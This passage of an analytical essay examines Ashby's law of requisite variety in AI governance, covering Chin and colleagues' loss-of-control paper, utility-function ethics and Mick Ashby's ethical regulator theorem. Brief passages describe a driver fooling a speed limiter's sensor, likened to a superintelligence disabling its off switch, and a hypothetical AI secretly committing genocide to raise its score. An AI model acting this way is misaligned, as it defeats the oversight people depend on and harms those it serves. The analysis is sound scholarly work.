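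They also apply variety to democracy, which has to be able to correct its own mistakes. They argue that a society might no longer count as democratic if its elections were too far apart, or if it couldn't remove a leader who threatened its foundations. A government can learn more about what voters want from more frequent elections. If there are only two parties, the winner's name carries at most 1 bit, so two elections in four years can carry twice as much as one.

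A procedure for removing leaders is useful because one response covers many kinds of misconduct, such as taking bribes, ignoring the courts or trying to cancel an election. It protects democracy only if legislators and judges are willing to use it. Applying requisite variety to democracy is an analogy until someone specifies which threats need different responses.

Chin and colleagues distinguish *intrinsic variety*, which is what a system can do, from *effective variety*, which is what it will do. If a manager limits a 5 kW heater to 2 kW to save fuel, the office will be cold in a blizzard even though the heater could have kept it warm at full power. Similarly, an agency that may withdraw a dangerous AI model from sale, but never dares to, protects people no better than an agency without that power. The first agency needs political support to use its power, while the second needs a new law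 to grant it.

They write that Ashby's law refers to effective variety, the responses a regulator actually uses. These do limit how well it does, but the law also applies to all the responses available to it, which limit how well it could do.

Chin and colleagues also describe a trade-off between variety and alignment, by which they mean agreement between goals. A delivery company that gives its drivers more freedom lets them handle more surprises, but gives them more ways to act against its interests. How much a rule limits the drivers' ability to handle surprises depends on which responses it removes. Banning parcel theft doesn't limit it at all, but a ban on leaving the planned route stops deliveries whenever a road floods.

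### Advice for organizations and humanity

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* uses the payments company Klarna as its main example for organizations. Klarna's AI assistant handled a reported 2.3 million conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for human staff. Klarna sharply slowed its hiring, but service then got worse, especially in unusual cases. Its chief executive conceded that cost-cutting had gone too far, and the company began hiring people again.

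Chin and colleagues recommend that a company treat an AI system like an employee it might promote, giving the system a little more responsibility at a time, in steps the company can reverse. When the system reaches a job that it does worse than the people it replaced, the company should go back a step. The company should also have a fallback for any work that would stop if it withdrew the system.

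A lack of variety could plausibly explain what went wrong at Klarna. The assistant may have been unable to offer a refund that an unusual complaint required, when a human could have offered it. But it may instead have had the right response available and chosen the wrong one. Someone would have to read the conversations that went badly to find out which happened, because figures on speed don't show it. The advice to proceed in reversible steps is good in either case, and would also be good if customers had found the assistant rude.

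AI can also give institutions more to deal with. Courts face fake evidence that is easy to make and hard to check, and scientific archives receive large numbers of poor papers. Chin and colleagues connect this with Brandolini's law, the claim that refuting nonsense takes about ten times as much energy as producing it. Variety, though, depends on how many different fakes there are, not on the total. Different fakes may each need their own check, but a thousand copies of one fake photograph need only one.

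One large archive now considers review articles and position papers in computer science only if they have already passed peer review elsewhere. The rule gives moderators one test they can apply to thousands of papers, not more ways to judge each one. It also delays good papers and leaves more of the reviewing to journals and conferences.

Chin and colleagues worry about humanity as a whole depending on a few suppliers. By late 2025, three companies provided an estimated 88 per cent of the language-model services that businesses paid to build into their own software. Models with similar designs and overlapping training data may make the same mistakes. The paper suggests obligations that increase with a company's importance to society, modelled on the rules for the world's largest banks. Regulators sort those banks into five groups with increasingly strict capital requirements, and keep the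 top group empty to discourage any bank from growing into it. The paper also suggests supporting new AI companies financially and setting up "data trusts". AI-generated content from established companies' products contaminates the available data, which makes later models harder to train, and the trusts are meant to stop those companies from cementing their lead as a result.

Chin and colleagues call this growing uniformity a loss of variety for the species. Part of the danger is almost the opposite. Suppose ten hospitals each depend on an AI scheduler that fails one day in a hundred:

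| | Ten schedulers that fail independently | One scheduler that all ten share |
|---|---|---|
| Possible patterns of failure | 1,024 | 2 |
| Average number of hospitals affected per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| All ten fail on the same day | once in 10²⁰ days | once in 100 days |

The shared scheduler makes the disturbances less varied, but the result is much worse because patients can't go to the next hospital when all ten have failed. Sharing a model can also reduce the variety of responses. If all ten hospitals ask the same model how to treat a new disease, they may all try the same drug, and none will discover that another works better. New competitors would reduce both dangers only if their models were really different.

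### Losing skills

In their advice for individuals, Chin and colleagues treat a loss of skill as a loss of variety. They describe three randomized trials in which Liu and colleagues (2026) gave people an AI assistant and then took it away without warning. In a test on fractions, these people solved 57 per cent of the problems, while people who had never had the assistant solved 73 per cent. Across the trials, the people who lost the assistant also gave up on more problems.

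AI can also let people do new things, such as writing software without knowing how to program, and the paper doesn't advise them to avoid it. People have always lost some skills to technology. Few can light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but this hardly matters if they can buy matches. Chin and colleagues recommend learning the basics before delegating them, as schools teach arithmetic before allowing calculators, and keeping human ability high enough that any loss isn't catastrophic.

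How people delegate to AI also affects what they learn. Chin and colleagues report that Randazzo and colleagues (2025) found three patterns among management consultants. Those who worked with AI at every stage, questioning and checking its output, learned new AI skills. Those who gave it selected tasks and kept the judgement to themselves improved in their own field. Those who handed over both the analysis and the evaluation developed neither AI skills nor expertise in their field.

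This is sensible advice, but the trials didn't measure variety. People in both groups could write any fraction, and the groups differed in how often they wrote the right one. Ashby used a separate word for this, *selection*, and connected it with intelligence.

### Ashby on intelligence

In his 1958 paper on requisite variety, Ashby treats intelligence as the "power of appropriate selection" and concludes that it can't exceed a person's capacity as a transducer. A transducer turns one kind of signal into another, as a typist turns speech into text. Ashby had already suggested, at the end of *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, that solving a problem largely means picking the right item from a set. *What is an intelligent machine?* (Ashby, 1961) applies the same limit to people and computers, neither of which can select better than chance without receiving and processing information.

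Suppose a librarian has to fetch one of 32 equally likely books, and the reader who wants it will answer only three yes-or-no questions. Three answers can form eight different patterns, so the librarian can be right for at most eight of the 32 books, or a quarter of the time. In general, with N equally likely items and b bits of information about which is wanted,

chance of selecting the right item ≤ 2ᵇ/N

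as long as 2ᵇ is no more than N. A superintelligent librarian with the same three answers and no other clues would do no better.

This is an upper limit on selection, so it supports the inference "little capacity, little selection". Two similar inferences are invalid.

One misreading of Ashby's law is "much variety, much intelligence". If a machine answers a 20-question exam by picking one of four options at random for each question, it can produce about 1.1 trillion different answer sheets, as many as the best pupil can, but on average it gets only five questions right. A large capacity for information doesn't guarantee intelligence either. A photocopier transmits millions of bits for every page it copies, but it can't answer any of the exam questions. Principia Cybernetica Web likewise notes that extra information "might be wasted".

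Extra variety can even make selection harder. *The Law of Requisite Knowledge*, a page based on the work of Francis Heylighen, points out that having many actions isn't enough if a system can't choose an appropriate one. With ten options per question instead of four, the random machine would have more variety but get only two answers right on average. A pupil who knew the subject would still do well. Similarly, a strong chess player beats a weak one even though both start with the same 20 legal moves.

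It is also invalid to infer that a less intelligent system cannot regulate a more intelligent one. A speed limiter on a lorry cuts the fuel supply when the lorry reaches a set speed, say 90 km/h. The driver is far more intelligent than the limiter and may have any number of reasons for wanting to go faster, but the limiter still works because it responds in the same way to every attempt to accelerate beyond 90.

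A clever driver might tamper with the speed sensor so that it reads 80 when the lorry is doing 100. The driver's intelligence would then have helped create a disturbance that the limiter can't detect, which is also the worry about a superintelligence disabling its off switch. But a less clever driver could do the same with instructions from a friend, and a much cleverer one might fail because the sensor is sealed inside the gearbox. To find out whether the limiter will work, an inspector has to check how easily someone could tamper with it.

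## Ethical theories for machines that cite the law

A machine that makes many kinds of decision needs a much fuller account of what people consider acceptable than a lorry's speed limiter, for which people only have to choose one number. Two proposals for supplying such an account cite Ashby's law. Nadisha-Marie Aliman and Leon Kester use the law to argue about what a machine's scoring system should take into account, and Mick Ashby makes it one of nine conditions for an ethical regulator.

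### Scoring the outcome or the action

A *utility function* gives each possibility a number, with higher numbers for better ones. A machine that maximizes utility predicts the likely results of each available action and picks the action with the highest expected utility. In the simplest case, utility depends only on the state of the world after the action, s', and the function is written U(s').

Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, argue that a utility function U(s'), which depends only on the resulting state s', can't have enough variety to match human moral intuitions. They propose replacing it with Uₓ(s, a, s'), which also depends on the starting state s, the action a and the person judging, x.

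Aliman and Kester apply Ashby's law by treating ethics as a security problem. An attacker looks for situations that an AI's ethical utility function scores differently than most people would, such as a cruel act that gets a high score. These situations are what Ashby calls disturbances. They write that the only way to respond is to increase the function's variety by encoding more relevant knowledge.

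U(s') can't distinguish a lie from the truth when both lead to the same s'. Suppose a care robot is meant to get a patient to take a tablet. It can say truthfully that the tablet lowers blood pressure, or falsely that it is a vitamin. The patient takes it either way, and the robot's description of the resulting state covers only the tablet and the patient's health.

| What the robot does | Resulting state | U(s') | One person's U(s, a, s') |
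|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | tablet taken, patient well | 10 | 10 |
| Lies | tablet taken, patient well | 10 | 4 |

U(s') has to give both rows the same score because they have the same s'. If the function also takes the action as an input, someone who disapproves of lying can give the second row a lower score. Someone who doesn't mind this lie can still give both rows 10, so the new function can express everything the old one could.

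This point is sound, and it doesn't depend on a regulator, a disturbance or a lower bound. A shop that prices shoes only by size can't charge more for a red pair than for a blue pair of the same size, whether or not anyone is trying to cheat the shop.

Ashby's law adds little even when there is an attacker. U(s') can take any number as its value, so it has enough possible responses. The no-repeat condition also fails, because the same low score is right for thousands of different cruel acts. U(s') goes wrong because two situations that deserve different scores have the same description, and a function must give them the same score. This could be stated in the information form of the law, but the definition of a function is enough. The argument uses requisite variety only as an analogy.

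Extra inputs don't always help. Including the colour of the robot's paint would let a utility function make more distinctions without bringing it any closer to people's moral views. If the score depended on how people feel when they watch a scene, an attacker might raise it by adding cheerful music. Aliman and Kester acknowledge that even a good utility function wouldn't protect a machine from someone who fooled its sensors.

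They have better support from psychology. According to the theory of dyadic morality, people judge an act immoral when they see someone intentionally harming a vulnerable victim. In one study, how quickly people called an act immoral predicted how quickly they called it harmful. If the theory is right, the output of a function that leaves out the agent, the act or the victim will often differ from people's judgments.

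Aliman and Kester's *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) gives a more alarming example than the lie. An AI told to make all people flourish secretly commits genocide, leaving only a few survivors, who know nothing about it and all flourish. A function that measures only the survivors' well-being would give this outcome a high score. A function that scores the whole transition from s to s' can also take the killing into account.

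They also claim that this kind of scoring avoids a problem in population ethics. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, can rank 10,000 billion people with barely acceptable lives above 10 billion very happy ones. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and Gustaf Arrhenius later proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy a certain set of ethical conditions. Aliman and Kester reply that the proof doesn't apply to rankings that depend on the mental states of the people making them. They point out that, to a member of the huge population, moving to the small one might involve genocide. That is a good reason to consider how a population came about. But if one person compares two policies that both start from today's world and use equally decent means, only the resulting populations differ, and the original problem still arises.

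### Putting the lie into the outcome

A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, can reply that the robot's description of the outcome left out relevant facts, namely that the patient now has a false belief about the tablet and that the robot lied. If s' includes either fact, the two rows of the table end in different states and U(s') can score them differently.

This reply always works mathematically. Let h be the whole history (s, a, s'), and define a new function V(h) = U(s, a, s'). V depends only on a "state", but that state now includes how it came about. This makes the list of states longer, since 10 ordinary states and 4 actions give 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 histories to score.

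*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) likewise points out that utility functions can express rule-based ethics. For example, a designer could give a very low score to every history that contains a broken promise. Philosophers call this kind of rewriting "consequentializing" a moral theory. Aliman and Kester deny in a footnote that they are doing this. A philosopher might also object that consequentialism has little content if everything about an action can count as one of its results. For an engineer, though, a rule and a utility function can produce exactly the same behaviour.

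So in practice, much depends on which facts the machine records. If the robot's list of actions contains only "speak to the patient", then even U(s, a, s') can't distinguish a lie from the truth. A detailed description of the outcome would separate the two better than such a coarse description of the action.

Engineers were also using scores of this form without relying on Ashby's law. Aliman and Kester note that in reinforcement learning, where a machine learns from rewards, the reward may depend on the resulting state alone or on the whole transition. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) generalizes such rewards into a moral judgement J(s, a, s'), which suits several ethical theories, including utilitarianism. In its example about a lost supply of insulin, the same action from the same starting state scores 0 if nothing changes and −10 if it leads to a death.

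Aliman and Kester's broader aim is to combine the concerns of different ethical theories. In their comparison, virtue ethics is about the agent, deontology about the action and consequentialism about the outcome, while their own framework covers all three and the person judging. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey, finds that combining ethical theories has become more popular because each has weaknesses that another can make up for. This reason doesn't depend on counting variety.

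### Whose scores?

Aliman and Kester admit that asking people to score every transition "would not scale in practice". For example, a machine that distinguishes 1,000 states and has 20 actions would have 20 million possible transitions. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need more than six years of nonstop scoring, and everyone else would have to do the same. Their own version allows states to vary continuously, which makes the number of transitions infinite.

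They therefore suggest an approximation in which people score measurable features instead of whole transitions:

U_total(s, a, s') = Σₙ Σᵢ wᵢⁿ fᵢⁿ(Cᵢ)

Here Cᵢ is a group of related measurements, such as several indicators of health. The function fᵢⁿ describes how person n's satisfaction changes with those measurements, and the weight wᵢⁿ is how much that group matters to person n. Each person's weights add up to 1. The formula adds up everyone's results. People would revise their choices at regular intervals, as they do in elections.

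Weights that add up to 1 don't put everyone on the same scale. Suppose three people each give the robot's truthful statement 5 points, for a total of 15. Two of them find the lie kinder and give it 8. If the third gives it 0, the lie wins by 16 to 15, but if the third gives it −40, the lie loses by −24 to 15. Nothing in the formula shows whether the third person chose −40 out of deep conviction or just from a habit of using large numbers.

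The total also does not depend on x. Aliman and Kester wanted a function that reflects the variety of human moral judgement, but adding the individual functions together gives each transition one score for everyone. If half the population thinks the lie is acceptable and half doesn't, whatever the machine does will go against the judgement of about half of them. A society may well need a single decision, but it gets one by discarding some of the variety in the individual functions.

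Aliman and Kester call more variety in the function the only possible response to the attacker, but later suggest also reducing the variety of people's moral judgements. They reason that if AI helped everyone achieve a high level of well-being, people would have more similar experiences and might agree more about ethics. This would remove rows from Ashby's table. But the prediction is a guess about psychology, and people with comfortable lives already disagree about eating meat. The proposal would also let the AI influence the opinions by which people judge it.

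### Nine requisites for an ethical regulator

Mick Ashby, a grandson of W. Ross Ashby, set out the *ethical regulator theorem* in *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* (2017) and revised it in a 2020 article with the same title. It states that nine requisites are necessary and sufficient for a regulator to be both effective and ethical:

| Requisite | What the regulator needs | Needed just to be effective? |
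|---|---|---|
| Purpose | clearly ranked goals | Yes |
| Truth | reliable information about the past and present | Yes |
| Variety | a wide enough range of possible actions | Yes |
| Predictability | a model that predicts what its actions will do | Yes |
| Intelligence | the ability to choose the best action | Yes |
| Influence | a way for its actions to affect the system | Yes |
| Ethics | clearly ranked rules | No |
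| Integrity | protection against tampering and rule-breaking | No |
| Transparency | a record that can prove it followed the rules | No |

Mick Ashby includes Ross Ashby's law as the requisite of variety and the good regulator theorem as the requisite of predictability. He uses "ethical" narrowly, to mean something close to "law-abiding". He accepts that a machine built this way might obey unjust laws, such as those of Nazi Germany, and leaves that problem to politics.

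Listing intelligence separately from variety distinguishes choosing well from having many options. Influence is also listed separately. A gun gives a robber more power over the victim, but Mick Ashby attributes this to influence, since using the gun is only one of the robber's options. Under this scheme, the firefighter whose hose doesn't reach the fire would also have too little influence. In *How to Apply the Ethical Regulator Theorem to Crises* (2018), he complains that people who work with his grandfather's law "overdiagnose" a lack of variety. He also rejects the idea that the part of a system with the most variety will control the rest.

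His wording of the law itself is less careful. He requires the range of actions to be "as rich as the range of potential disturbances or situations", which leaves out the no-repeat condition, as many other restatements do.

### Is the theorem proved?

To prove that each requisite is necessary, Mick Ashby asks readers to cover it with a thumb in a diagram and consider whether the rest could still work. Covering variety removes all choice of action, so the test can show at most that a regulator needs some choice, which may be far less than the theorem demands. Some defences, like the tortoise's shell, work without any choice. If Mick Ashby replied that a shell isn't a cybernetic regulator, he would be making choice necessary by definition instead of proving that it is.

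The thumb test doesn't establish that an ethical system must be transparent, either. Under Mick Ashby's "law of ethical transparency", a truly ethical system must always be able to prove afterwards that it acted ethically. But someone who finds a wallet and pushes it through the owner's letterbox at night has behaved ethically, and may have no way to prove it. Such proof is a reasonable thing to require of a police robot, but the requirement is Mick Ashby's choice.

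The argument that the nine requisites are sufficient is even weaker. Mick Ashby reports that none of the systems he has considered relies on anything outside the list. He grants that a single counterexample would refute the claim, but says he would then add the missing requisite and make the claim again. A list that anyone can extend whenever it fails is a research programme and does not prove that nine items are enough. Later in the same article he adds a tenth requisite, "empathic love", yet the W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive's *Ethical Systems & Ethical Cybernetics* still presents the original nine as necessary and sufficient.

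Counterexamples are also hard to find because the categories are so broad. The 2018 paper puts timing under variety and up-to-date information under truth, so a regulator that chooses correctly but acts too late doesn't show that speed is a tenth requisite. If a regulator has "enough" of each requisite only when it succeeds, then having enough of all nine guarantees success by definition.

The 2020 article also undermines its own guarantee. It says the nine properties ensure that a system will behave ethically, but accepts that an "ethically adequate" system will sometimes break a rule, for example because a neural network mistakes a boy leading a cow for a calf leading a man. People can use the regulator's record to explain the accident, but the regulator still caused it. The claim that the properties are "necessary and sufficient" is therefore mostly a stipulation about what to call an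 ethical regulator.

The list may still be useful as a checklist. For each requisite, evaluators ask how the system could fail, how they could improve it and whether it is adequate, for a total of 27 questions. Mick Ashby applies these questions to the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic control system could push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two crashes killed 346 people. He lists 15 problems that the questions could have revealed. Only two concern variety, and one of these is that switching off the system also disabled the pilots' electric trim switches. But he compiled these problems after the crashes, when people already knew where to look. A fairer test would give the questions to engineers reviewing an unfamiliar design with planted faults, and compare their results with those of engineers using an ordinary safety review.

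Neither this theorem nor Aliman and Kester's proposal seems to have attracted much detailed criticism, although Yampolskiy cites both authors' work. *Ethical Regulator Theorem* (2018), a blog post about a talk at the Cybernetics Society's anniversary, calls the talk "strangely naive in some ways" but credits it with prompting a lot of discussion.

### Ethics modules from a central authority

Mick Ashby wants machines to get their rules from *ethics modules*, pieces of software that each cover one area of law. A robot that carries a gun and drives on roads would need modules for gun law and traffic rules, and it could not fire its gun or drive without the corresponding module. At a border, the robot would switch to the other country's modules. A self-driving car entering India, for example, might have to give cows a higher priority.

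In the 2017 version, "a central authority that is run by humans" issues the modules, and legislation makes every autonomous AI system obey them. The 2020 version allows for national and international authorities, which could be independent of the legislature. They would send out corrections the way Microsoft sends out Windows updates.

Mick Ashby's *Problems with Abstract Observers and Advantages of a Model-Centric Cybernetics Paradigm* (2022) explains how a machine might enforce such rules. A separate supervisor predicts the result of each action the robot plans and vetoes any that are unacceptable. The robot then has to make a new plan. The supervisor might be a standard product that manufacturers could add to any robot.

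The law of requisite variety partly supports the veto, because cancelling an action is enough whenever doing nothing is acceptable. But if a car is about to hit a cow, vetoing a left turn doesn't prevent the collision. Mick Ashby would have the supervisor veto inaction too, but if the only alternative is to hit a dog, the car needs a rule for choosing which animal to hit.

Rules can also take away useful responses, and the 2020 article accounts for this by subtracting ethics from variety in a formula for effectiveness. But the subtraction means that every rule appears to reduce effectiveness, even one like the ban on parcel theft, which removes no response that a delivery driver needs.

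Ashby's law limits what a regulator can do with a given set of responses, whoever wrote the rules for choosing among them, so it doesn't favour a central authority. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* makes a similar point about the good regulator theorem, which may support the need for a model but can't supply the model's legal content.

If anything, requisite variety is a reason to doubt that an authority could write all the rules in advance. Suppose a self-driving ambulance has one module for traffic and another for patient care. Breaking the speed limit may be justified for a patient in cardiac arrest, but not for one with a sprained ankle. A fixed ranking of the two modules leads to the same decision in both cases, just as U(s') assigns the same score to the truth and the lie. The authority can add a rule for cardiac arrest only if somebody thinks of that case.

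Mick Ashby expects lawmakers to settle such dilemmas in advance, and writes that modules can provide rules for "all conceivable situations". Recent work is more cautious. *Accounting for Context* (2026) warns that some rule-based ethical theories perform poorly in unexpected situations, and recommends that machines rely on them less in those situations. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes software, closely related to the ethics module, that monitors a robot as it runs and corrects it when a rule applies. This approach assumes that the rules are complete for their intended context, which is more plausible for a robot in one care home than for every robot in a country. The software tracks only the facts that bear on those rules, so it doesn't need a complete description of the robot.

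Other arguments support centralization better than Ashby's law does. Mick Ashby points out that centralization would make liability clearer. A manufacturer could be liable if its car failed to load the Indian module and killed a cow, but not if the official module had given cows the wrong priority. An authority could also keep updating machines after their manufacturer went bankrupt. Manufacturers have handled updates badly before, and he cites research that found 87 per cent of Android devices insecure in 2015.

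Several of the benefits come from keeping the ethical rules in a separate component, no matter who supplies it. *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (2021) argues that such a component can explain its evaluations to people, adapt to new circumstances and work with many different agents. Competing suppliers could provide all three benefits if they agreed on a common standard.

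A single authority would also spread its mistakes to every machine at once, just as the AI scheduler shared by ten hospitals would spread its mistakes to all ten. The cryptographic signatures that Mick Ashby recommends would let machines verify that an update came from the authority, but not that the rules in it were right. The authority could limit the damage by sending each update to a few hundred machines first.
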